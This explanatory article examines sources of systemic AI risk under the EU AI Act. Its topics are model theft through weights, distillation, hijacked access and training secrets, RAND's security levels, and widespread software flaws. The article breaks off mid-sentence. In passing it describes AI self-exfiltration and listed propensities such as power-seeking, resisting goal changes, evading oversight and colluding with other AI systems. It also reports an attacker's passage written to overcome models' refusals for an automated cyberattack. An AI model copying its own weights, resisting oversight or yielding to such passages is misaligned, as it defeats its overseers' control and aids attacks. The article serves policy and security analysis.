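# Sources of systemic AI risk: how model theft, software vulnerabilities and actors' intentions combine

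## What is a source of systemic AI risk?

A source of systemic AI risk is a factor that, alone or together with others, can lead to society-wide harm through the most capable AI models. The term comes from the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, which requires companies that provide such models to assess and reduce systemic risks, "including their sources". One way to meet that duty is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that independent experts wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) mentioned model theft and widespread cyber vulnerabilities as examples, and counted actors and their intentions among the sources. The final text on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (July 2025), lists 37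 possible sources, from a model's skill at attacking computers to the number of people who might want to misuse it.

Model theft, software flaws and hostile intentions create risk mostly in combination. Somebody has to run a stolen model or exploit a server flaw before either has any effect, and a would-be attacker without tools or targets poses little danger.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many tasks and serve as a component in many products. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. Other developers keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model over the internet, so a thief who copies the weights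 gains more control over the model than paying customers have.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act and in finance

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on a model and the customers who use them. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic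 steps). Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

Economists had long used the phrase "systemic risk" for threats to the financial system. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it to the financial literature of the 1980s and 1990s, and to earlier experience with bank runs in the 1930s. For example, one bank fails and cannot repay the banks that lent to it. Depositors at other banks panic and withdraw their money, and sound banks fail too. Kaufman and Scott, whose definition is among the most cited, describe breakdowns "in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The danger comes from the links between institutions as much as from the weakness of any one of them. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, puts more weight on the outcome.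 Its definition, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies to AI, requires an impaired financial system and possible serious damage to the real economy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "systemic" in a third sense, for risks that follow from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Its other two categories are misuse and malfunctions. An attack with a stolen model would count as misuse in this scheme, although the categories can overlap. The same attack can be a systemic risk under the AI Act.

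### Source, hazard, event, consequence and vulnerability

The international standard ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), predates the AI Act and defines a risk source as an element that "alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". The glossary of the final Code uses almost the same wording, with "factor" for "element" and "systemic risk" for "risk". Under both definitions, a factor that would be harmless by itself is still a source if it can cause harm in combination with others.

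ISO defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it only as harm, mostly to people outside the company that made the model. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) warns that this difference between standards often causes confusion.

An attack on a hospital shows how the related terms differ. The hospital keeps patient records on a server whose software has an unrepaired flaw, and a criminal group has an AI model that can write code to exploit such flaws. The group, its desire for ransom money and the model's ability are risk sources. They are also hazards, a term that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), an identical edition of ISO's vocabulary, uses only for sources of potential harm. The flaw is a vulnerability, a property of the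 server that makes it susceptible to those sources. The break-in is the event, and the operations the hospital has to cancel are a consequence.

"Source" is a broader term than "hazard". Moving the hospital's records to a cheaper supplier may turn out well or badly. The move is a source of risk in ISO's sense, though few people would call it a hazard. An event can also be a source. The break-in is one if the group copies passwords that could let it into the hospital's suppliers next.

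Drafts of the Code used these words more loosely. In 2024 they gave widespread cyber vulnerabilities as an example of a source, but in ISO's vocabulary these are a susceptibility to a source. The difference matters little here, because a flaw that thousands of organisations share is also an element that can give rise to risk in combination with an attacker. The first draft also treated "drivers of risks" as another name for sources, whereas ISO keeps "risk driver" for a factor with a major influence on risk, so a minor source would not be a driver.

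### From the first draft to the final Code

Section 6.3 of the first draft defined sources as elements that produce risks, alone or together, and gave events, components, and actors with their intentions or activities as examples. A bracket directly after the word "risks" gave two more examples, "model theft or widespread cyber vulnerabilities". Read strictly, this makes theft and vulnerabilities examples of risks rather than sources. The list below the definition shows that theft is a source, since it includes "model exfiltration (e.g. model leakage/theft)", but it has no separate entry for widespread vulnerabilities.

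Appendix 1.3 of the final Code keeps the draft's division into three groups and calls the whole list non-exhaustive.

Capabilities are what a model can do, and 14 are listed as sources of systemic risk. The first three are offensive cyber skills; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) skills; and capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights. The next five are manipulation and deception, autonomous operation, learning new tasks, long-range planning, and the model's reasoning about itself, which includes noticing that it is being tested. The last six are evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, automating AI research, handling several kinds of data such as text and images, using software tools, and controlling physical systems.

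Propensities are what a model tends to do. The ten entries cover misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, hallucination (making things up), discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, and lawlessness. They also cover power-seeking or harmful resistance to changes to its goals, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

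Affordances are what a model's configuration and setting allow it to do. The Code groups them with other contextual factors, 13 in all. Some concern how the model is equipped and handled: its access to tools and computing power, how far its use can scale up, how the developer releases it, how closely people oversee it, how easily an attacker can remove its guardrails or copy its weights, and how secure the infrastructure is. Others concern the world around it: the number of users, the balance between attackers and defenders, the vulnerability of the environment that the model may affect, and interactions with other AI systems. The remaining two are poor explainability and use of a model for unsuitable tasks.

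A model may be able to find flaws in software, which is a capability, but rarely attack anything unless asked, which is a propensity. Whether it has internet access and who holds its weights are affordances. Model theft and actors' intentions also belong to this group, and an evaluation that measures only what a model can do will miss them.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
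|---|---|---|
| Names of the groups | "Dangerous" capabilities and propensities | Capabilities and propensities |
| Theft | "Model exfiltration" | "Vulnerability to model exfiltration" |
| Security | Part of a propensity, "lack of reliability and security" | A contextual factor, "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" |
| Hostile actors | Their number, capacity and willingness | Their potential number, capacity and motivation |
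| Surroundings | "Societal vulnerability or adaptation" | Vulnerability of the specific environment affected |
| Automated AI research | A type of systemic risk | A capability |
| Who drives a risk, and whether on purpose | Two dimensions of a risk's nature | No separate dimension |
| Technology readiness, feedback loops | Among the sources | Absent |

Dropping "dangerous" fits the contents better, since the drafters had conceded in 2024 that many of the capabilities also have beneficial uses. The change from "theft" to "vulnerability to theft" is more substantial, because a provider can examine a vulnerability before anyone has stolen anything. The glossary defines exfiltration broadly, to cover access to weights or their transfer out of secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor".

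Widespread software flaws have no clear entry in the list. "Infrastructure security" comes directly after exfiltration and most naturally refers to the systems on which a model is stored and run, so an assessor has to bring in flaws in other software through the vulnerability of the environment or the balance between attackers and defenders. Actors are also less prominent than in the first draft, which had a scheme for classifying each risk by the actor behind it (a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or nobody identifiable) and by whether the harm was intentional. In the final text, human attackers appear mainly as part of one contextual factor, and unintended harm by AI systems appears under propensities.

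The drafters also named four specified systemic risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) but did not state which of the listed sources lead to which risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of AI benchmarks, had to supply these links through expert discussion. It linked CBRN risks to a model's knowledge of the subject combined with two propensities, harmful use of capabilities and lawlessness. Another team could reasonably link the sources and risks differently.

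### Other lists of sources

The Code's list rests largely on judgement and negotiation. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) took a more systematic approach in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which appeared in the same month as the Code's first draft. They searched three academic databases for work on AI and large-scale harm. They tested two sets of search terms and kept the one for which about a quarter of the results were relevant, compared with 13 percent for the other. This search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after duplicates were removed. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents, and a closer check reduced these to 86.

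"A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI" draws on 86 papers to identify 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. It also identifies 50 sources of systemic risk, including races between developers, dependence on a few providers, terrorist access to powerful AI and "algorithmic monoculture", the dominance of a few models whose failure would affect everyone who relies on them at once.

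The review by Uuk and colleagues lists sources of systemic AI risk that academics had written about by 2024. They state that they did not evaluate whether any source or risk is plausible. They also did not rank the sources or measure how one affects another, although they suggest that connections between sources could make risks more likely and more severe. Many of the 86 documents were not peer-reviewed, and the reviewers extracted the risks and sources in a rapid reading. They called the result a first version and announced a fuller one.

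None of the 50 entries mentions model theft or flaws in ordinary software. This may be due more to the search than to the level of danger. The search used phrases such as "existential risk" and "societal harm", which are unlikely to appear in a paper on protecting servers.

In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogued risk sources for people who write safety standards. They arranged the catalogue largely by stages in a model's life and listed countermeasures alongside the sources. They used ISO's definition of a risk source and noted that other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same idea. Their sources include human actions, failures to act, and safety measures that do not work as intended.

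This catalogue covers model theft. One entry describes how people with legitimate access can leak weights, a danger that grows with each person who gains access. Another concerns weights that a developer has released or lost in a security breach. The developer can no longer withdraw such a model from use because it does not control the copies. The catalogue is a checklist, however, so it may be incomplete, and its risks may not all deserve equal attention. It also departs from its own definition, under which sources causally precede harms, by listing "damage to critical infrastructure" as a source.

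ISO/IEC 23894, guidance published in 2023, is older than both and has a short annex entitled "Risk sources". The annex is informative, which means it sets no requirements. The standard takes its terms from ISO 31000 and is meant for organisations that develop or use AI and want to manage the resulting risks to themselves. An organisation can follow such guidance well and still overlook a source of risk that harms others, such as weak protection for a model that criminals would use against strangers.

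### Does "systemic" only mean "large"?

Several scholars object that the Act calls risks "systemic" when they are merely large. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that in finance the failure begins inside a system and spreads through its internal links, whereas the Act also covers harm that arises where a model meets society. Carey concludes that the term stands in for uncertainty about what these models will do. Hacker and colleagues similarly argue that the definition rests on the capabilities of single advanced models, which are components, while research on systemic risk studies interactions. Uuk and colleagues, however, accept the broader meaning and use "systemic" for large-scale societal risks.

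The Act partly addresses this. Its third condition, spread along the value chain, describes a real mechanism. When hundreds of products depend on one model, a fault in that model can appear in all of them at once, much as many banks can suffer from one bad investment they all hold. The Act's preamble, in *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, also includes the risk that one event sets off "a chain reaction" affecting a whole city, field of activity or community. The EU's 2010 definition of systemic risk for its financial watchdog refers to disruption with serious consequences and does not mention contagion either.

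Appendix 1.2 of the Code gives more detailed criteria for systemic risk. Its three essential characteristics repeat the conditions of Article 3(65). It adds six contributing characteristics: the risk grows with a model's capabilities, grows with its reach, materialises fast, compounds or cascades, is hard to reverse, and has an asymmetric impact, meaning that a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

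Only one of the six, compounding or cascading, describes failure that spreads from one part of a system to another. High velocity makes a cascade harder to stop, but a fast harm need not cascade. Asymmetric impact concerns how much harm a few actors can cause, so one person releasing a dangerous pathogen would fit it even if no institution caused another to fail. The other three concern size and permanence. Since all six are only contributing factors, a risk can qualify as systemic without any cascade. The objection is therefore right about the legal definition, and the Code only partly answers it. The Code's emphasis on speed also differs from the academic literature, where Uuk and colleagues found systemic risks to be mostly gradual and cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident.

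Whether a harm counts as systemic can depend on the definition. If attackers use one flaw to disable software that hospitals, banks and power companies share, and the failures spread between them, the result is systemic under both the Act's definition and the one used in financial economics. If a group uses a stolen model to build a weapon, the harm may be enormous and may meet the Act's definition, but a financial economist would call it systemic only if it caused knock-on failures.

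The requirement that a risk be "specific" to the most advanced capabilities is harder to interpret. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The first requires a whole new category of harm, which would exclude almost every risk, since older models can also assist cyberattacks. The second counts risks from ordinary abilities such as writing text, which would include large-scale discrimination and false information. They would welcome that result but conclude that the law points to the third reading, under which a risk is systemic when the most advanced models make it significantly more likely or severe than lesser models do. The experts who chaired the drafting of the final chapter also wanted the duties to apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models, and assumed that the duties would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

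On that reading, whether a risk counts as systemic depends on the date. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem", because an older model can lose its classification as newer ones appear, even though its risks have not changed. The same would hold for a stolen copy, which keeps its abilities as newer models overtake it. A defender of the rule could fairly reply that the copy adds little risk once similar abilities are available elsewhere, but that is no reason to think the total danger has fallen. Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk independently of how advanced a model is, and use explicit thresholds, such as training compute, benchmark scores or company size, to decide which providers have the duties.

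## What does the theft of a model add to the risk?

Theft gives a capable model, or the means to build one, to people the developer would not have chosen. It can also free them from the developer's safeguards: refusals trained into the model, filters that block dangerous requests, and staff who look for abuse and close accounts. The added danger depends on what the thief takes and what they could have obtained legally.

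Model theft can take four forms. A thief can steal the weights, which are the model itself, or copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A thief can also use a stolen or resold account to access a model that stays on its developer's servers, or steal training secrets, the unpublished methods the developer used to build the model.

| What the thief takes | What the thief gains | What the thief still lacks | Do the developer's safeguards and monitoring apply? | Can the developer reverse the loss? |
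|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, ready to run and alter | Computing power to run it; later versions | No, apart from refusals, which further training can remove | No |
| Abilities, by distillation | A separate model with some of the same skills | The original model; computing power and staff for training | Only while the thief collects outputs | No, but it can stop further collection |
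| Access | Use of the model, often at someone else's expense | Any copy of the model | Partly, but the account points to the wrong person | Yes, but not the effects of earlier use |
| Training secrets | A better way to build future models | Computing power, data and engineers | No | No |

### Weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out the case for guarding weights. Building a frontier model, one that matches the most capable of its time, takes vast computing power, data and technical skill. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the finished weights can skip all this. They still need computing power to run the model, but RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). They also need the model's architecture,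 the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

A stolen model runs on the thief's machines, where the developer cannot see requests, apply filters or close an account. RAND reported that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked beyond recovery, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The thief does not get the developer's later improvements, so the copy falls behind unless whoever holds it can develop it further.

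An AI system with access to its developer's computers might also copy its own weights to outside computers, which is called self-exfiltration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures to block harm from the company's own models, along with confining them to closed test environments.

### Distilled abilities

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It counts as theft here when they do it to someone else's model without permission.

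The result is a separate model, which its owner can run, alter or publish. The original developer can refuse suspicious requests and close accounts during the collection, but has no control over the new model afterwards. The copying is also partial, because questions about programming mostly transfer programming skill, and the new model may remain weaker at everything else.

Developers that use distillation still need resources. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million worth of computing. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments from this figure, which many people took as the cost of catching up with US companies. They cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

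Reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model produces on the way to an answer, are especially useful for distillation because they contain the method as well as the result. In October 2026 the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival system. Xint did not show that any company had used such a transfer to train a model.

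### The September 2026 advisory

US accusations against Chinese developers escalated during 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's outputs on an industrial scale. It had detected more than 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee the same month, and Mahmood's *Written Testimony* to that committee cited the memo in April when discussing distillation attacks. A week later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

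In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but complain that the six companies broke the US developers' terms of use, evaded regional restrictions and made distillation the core of their development strategy.

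The agencies state that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. Alibaba allegedly copied skills in software engineering and customer service, while StepFun allegedly copied skills in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. Z.AI had allegedly distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The companies allegedly spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers and proxy services so that no single provider could see the whole campaign.

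The agencies' account lists models, periods and skills, but not the records an outsider would need to check them. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work. Scale alone is weak evidence for this, because billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions used to train a frontier model. However, a small amount of good data can matter a great deal in the later stages of training, and the agencies say the companies used much of the distilled data there.

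Some of the dates also conflict. The agencies place DeepSeek's extraction between late 2024 and mid-2025 and link it to V3 and to R1, which came out in early 2025. But their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released after that period, in August and September 2025. Later versions of the DeepSeek models might explain the link to V3 and R1, but not the mid-2025 end date. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that the company could simply have downloaded. These problems are a reason for caution about the details, but they do not refute the main allegation, which fits what Anthropic had reported from its own accounts.

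China has rejected the accusations in general terms. Before the advisory appeared, the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier versions of them and told reporters that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights" (TechRadar). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the US campaign as preparation for export controls and sanctions on models and algorithms. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, covered the September allegations at length, but none of the six companies appears to have published a detailed reply.

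The agencies recommend that US developers watch for unusual patterns of use, share intelligence with each other and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful. If a developer mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, that customer receives worse answers without knowing it.

The level of risk depends partly on what the new models are used for. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, examined Chinese research papers on distillation and found that people affiliated with the military, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had done much of the work on avoiding detection. It also found distilled models being used or proposed for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. Such uses would need no further theft, because the user already has the distilled model.

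### Stolen and resold access

LLMjacking is the theft of access to someone else's language model, either with a stolen key (a password for software) or through a server its owner left open. The attacker can use the model but does not get a copy of it.

In 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*). Most of the requests were attempts to find models, test stolen keys or find exposed settings, so the number indicates how common such attempts are, not how often they succeed.

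One group sent the decoy its full instructions for an automated attack. The hijacked model was supposed to look for new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of the hijacked service would have paid for the computing, and the attackers would have stayed anonymous and avoided the bans that a provider imposes for abuse.

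The developer's safeguards still matter in such a case. The group's instructions included a long passage meant to overcome commercial models' refusals, which would have been unnecessary for a model that didn't refuse. A provider that notices the abuse can also disable the key. But if the hijacked model is an open-weight one on a private server, the only monitoring is whatever the server's owner has set up.

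Other people buy access from middlemen. "Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access" describes resellers who run proxy servers between customers and US developers, keep the customers' requests and sell the records as training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a similar network of proxies, called "transfer stations", as one route Chinese companies used for distillation. Resold access therefore supplies data for distillation, and even a temporary loss of control over an account can help others copy a model's abilities permanently.

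A developer can only partly reverse this kind of theft, as an incident at Anthropic shows. In April 2026 the company learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and were using models for purposes outside their work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day, and nobody took any weights. If someone had copied the weights, closing the route would not have stopped them from using the model. As it was, Anthropic still could not take back any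 answers the contractors had already received.

### Training secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable because they reduce the other resources needed to build AI systems. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

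Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method does not immediately give the thief a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A company that had stolen it before publication could have used it on successive generations of models.

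A thief who steals a method for building models needs computing power, data and engineers to use it, so a small criminal group would gain little directly. But the group could sell the method to a company or state that has these resources. The original developer has no safeguards or monitoring in the resulting models, and people who have learned the method cannot unlearn it. The method loses value over time as other researchers discover it or something better.

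Secrets are also harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and a developer can keep them on a few servers. A training method, by contrast, may fit into a few sentences. It exists in code, documents and employees' memories, and can leak in casual conversation. The 20 experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated leaks through people and poor procedures as highly feasible for attackers of every skill level.

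### RAND's attackers and security levels

Current discussion of model theft relies largely on a scale from a 2024 RAND report. For the report, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing employees and taking over a building by force. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five categories of attackers, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand the attackers in the corresponding category.

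| Attackers | Security level | Examples of protection added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| OC2: professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | SL3 | Restricted software for any work with the weights, two independent layers of security |
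| OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it. A strong defence against one method does not make up for a weak defence against another. Good software security, for example, is of little use if an employee can take a copy of the model. Distillation is among the 38 methods, so even a company with perfectly secure servers could have its model's abilities copied through the accounts it sells to customers.

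RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of their operations. Its definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that one could plausibly make that claim. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It judged that the products and standard practices then available would not let any developer defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it expected SL5 to require help from national security agencies.

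The scale summarises expert judgement, because too few thefts of weights are known to test it against. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warned that it may have underestimated the threat, because the most advanced attacks often stay secret for years.

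In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five levels for training secrets, matching those for model weights. The two scales are separate, so a company could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets.

### Which levels have developers reached?

Of the leading developers, Anthropic has come closest to a public answer, although it uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL). Under its 2025 policy, a model meets the ASL-3 Security Standard if it is "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". This standard resembles RAND's SL3 but is narrower. In May 2025 Anthropic revised the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats the standard covers. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company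 that meets the revised ASL-3 standard has not necessarily reached SL3.

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that it keeps the ASL-3 protections for all the company's models and extends security to cover insider threats. The policy also recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive, and cites RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4).

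A recommendation for the industry is weaker than a commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that some of Anthropic's measures, including a RAND security level, now depend on other companies doing the same. Anthropic argues that it might otherwise fall behind its competitors, and that this would be bad for safety. thezvi objects that Anthropic should at least try very hard to do what it thinks everyone should have to do.

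Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have stated which of RAND's levels it has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker could only estimate the industry's level because companies do not disclose theirs. Without a stated level, outsiders cannot tell which thieves a company expects to stop. Companies have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since a detailed account of their defences would help attackers, but stating a level would not require one. The clearest public standard, Anthropic's ASL-3, addresses non-state attackers and gives no assurance against the state operations in OC4 and OC5.

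### Does theft matter if a similar model is free to download?

A thief gains little by stealing a model if an open-weight model is just as capable. RAND accepts the simplest version of this argument, that guarding particular copies of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them. Similarly, the EU Code exempts a model from its security duties if a more capable one is available for download.

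The argument became stronger in 2026. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Fortune (2026) described as close to the leading proprietary systems in coding and agentic work. Even before its release, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose between hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). These rankings show that many customers consider open models good enough for ordinary work at a low price, but not that the models equal the best closed ones at finding software flaws or at other tasks where misuse could cause great harm.

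*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a capability. As hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, the cost of reproducing the capability falls and more actors find it worth acquiring. On this view, theft gives the thief early access to something that would have become cheaper anyway. If open models catch up with a new model after six months, someone who steals its weights on the first day has the capability six months early, while someone who steals them in the fifth month gains only a few weeks. Even a few months can matter, because defenders may need that time to repair the flaws that the new model can find.

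The argument from substitutes is weakest for models that a developer has withheld. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited access to selected defenders because the model could identify and exploit serious software flaws. No one else could legally use it. A theft then would have given attackers the same tool while the defenders were still repairing their software.

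A developer or a country can also lose its lead through theft. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation considerably reduces the time and money a company needs to train a frontier model. Anthropic is most concerned about authoritarian governments using powerful AI for military purposes and repression, whether or not the models are open. It argues that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military and security services. Giving the public a free substitute does not reduce this danger. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter because it competes with the Chinese developers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more cautious and say it is highly contested whether the spread of general improvements in AI is good or bad for society overall.

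Finally, the substitutes may depend on theft. If the US agencies are right that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, then distillation helped create the open model that is said to make theft unimportant. It would also have spread the copied abilities further than most thefts of weights, because anyone can download Kimi K3, while a thief might keep stolen weights private. How much distillation helped is unknown. The agencies call the amount of Claude data "significant" but do not estimate how much worse Kimi K3 would have been without it, or how much later it would have appeared.

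## What do widespread software vulnerabilities add to the risk?

An attacker who has stolen or downloaded a capable AI model still needs a way into other people's computers, and software vulnerabilities provide one. How far a single attack can spread depends largely on how many organisations have the same flaw and how long they take to repair it.

### From discovery to exploitation

Most vulnerabilities begin as a programmer's mistake, such as letting a program accept more text than it has room to store. The mistake can go unnoticed for years. An honest researcher who finds it, perhaps with an AI model, reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The maintainers write a patch, a correction to the code, and usually publish it with a description of the flaw and a number from a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Every organisation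 that runs the software then has to install the patch.

| State of the flaw | What still has to happen | Who could exploit it now |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found it | Discovery | Nobody |
| A researcher has found it | Confirmation and a report to the maintainers | Anyone else who finds it independently |
| The maintainers know | Writing and testing a patch | The same people, and anyone who obtains the report |
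| The patch is public | Installation by each user | Anyone who studies the announcement or the patch |
| An organisation has installed the patch | A check for earlier break-ins | Nobody, although intruders may already be inside |

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Google's threat researchers attribute the rise in exploitation during 2026 to fast attacks on high-risk flaws, many of which already had patches, rather than to a surge in "zero-days", flaws that attackers use before the maintainers know about them. The researchers think attackers may be using language models to compare the code (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

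An organisation may have only a day to react after flaws in its software are published. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on a free health-record system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. On 8 November, the security company VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the system and set up vulnerable decoy servers in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, in which intruders stole database passwords and installed back doors. Decoys cannot show how many real clinics were attacked in the same way. None of the flaws was on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, so a clinic that relied on that list would have had no warning.

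Most organisations take far longer than a day to patch flaws. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). These figures come from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so practice may have changed. The telecoms company Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws it detected from the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Since June, CISA has required federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

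Estimates of how fast attackers move vary widely:

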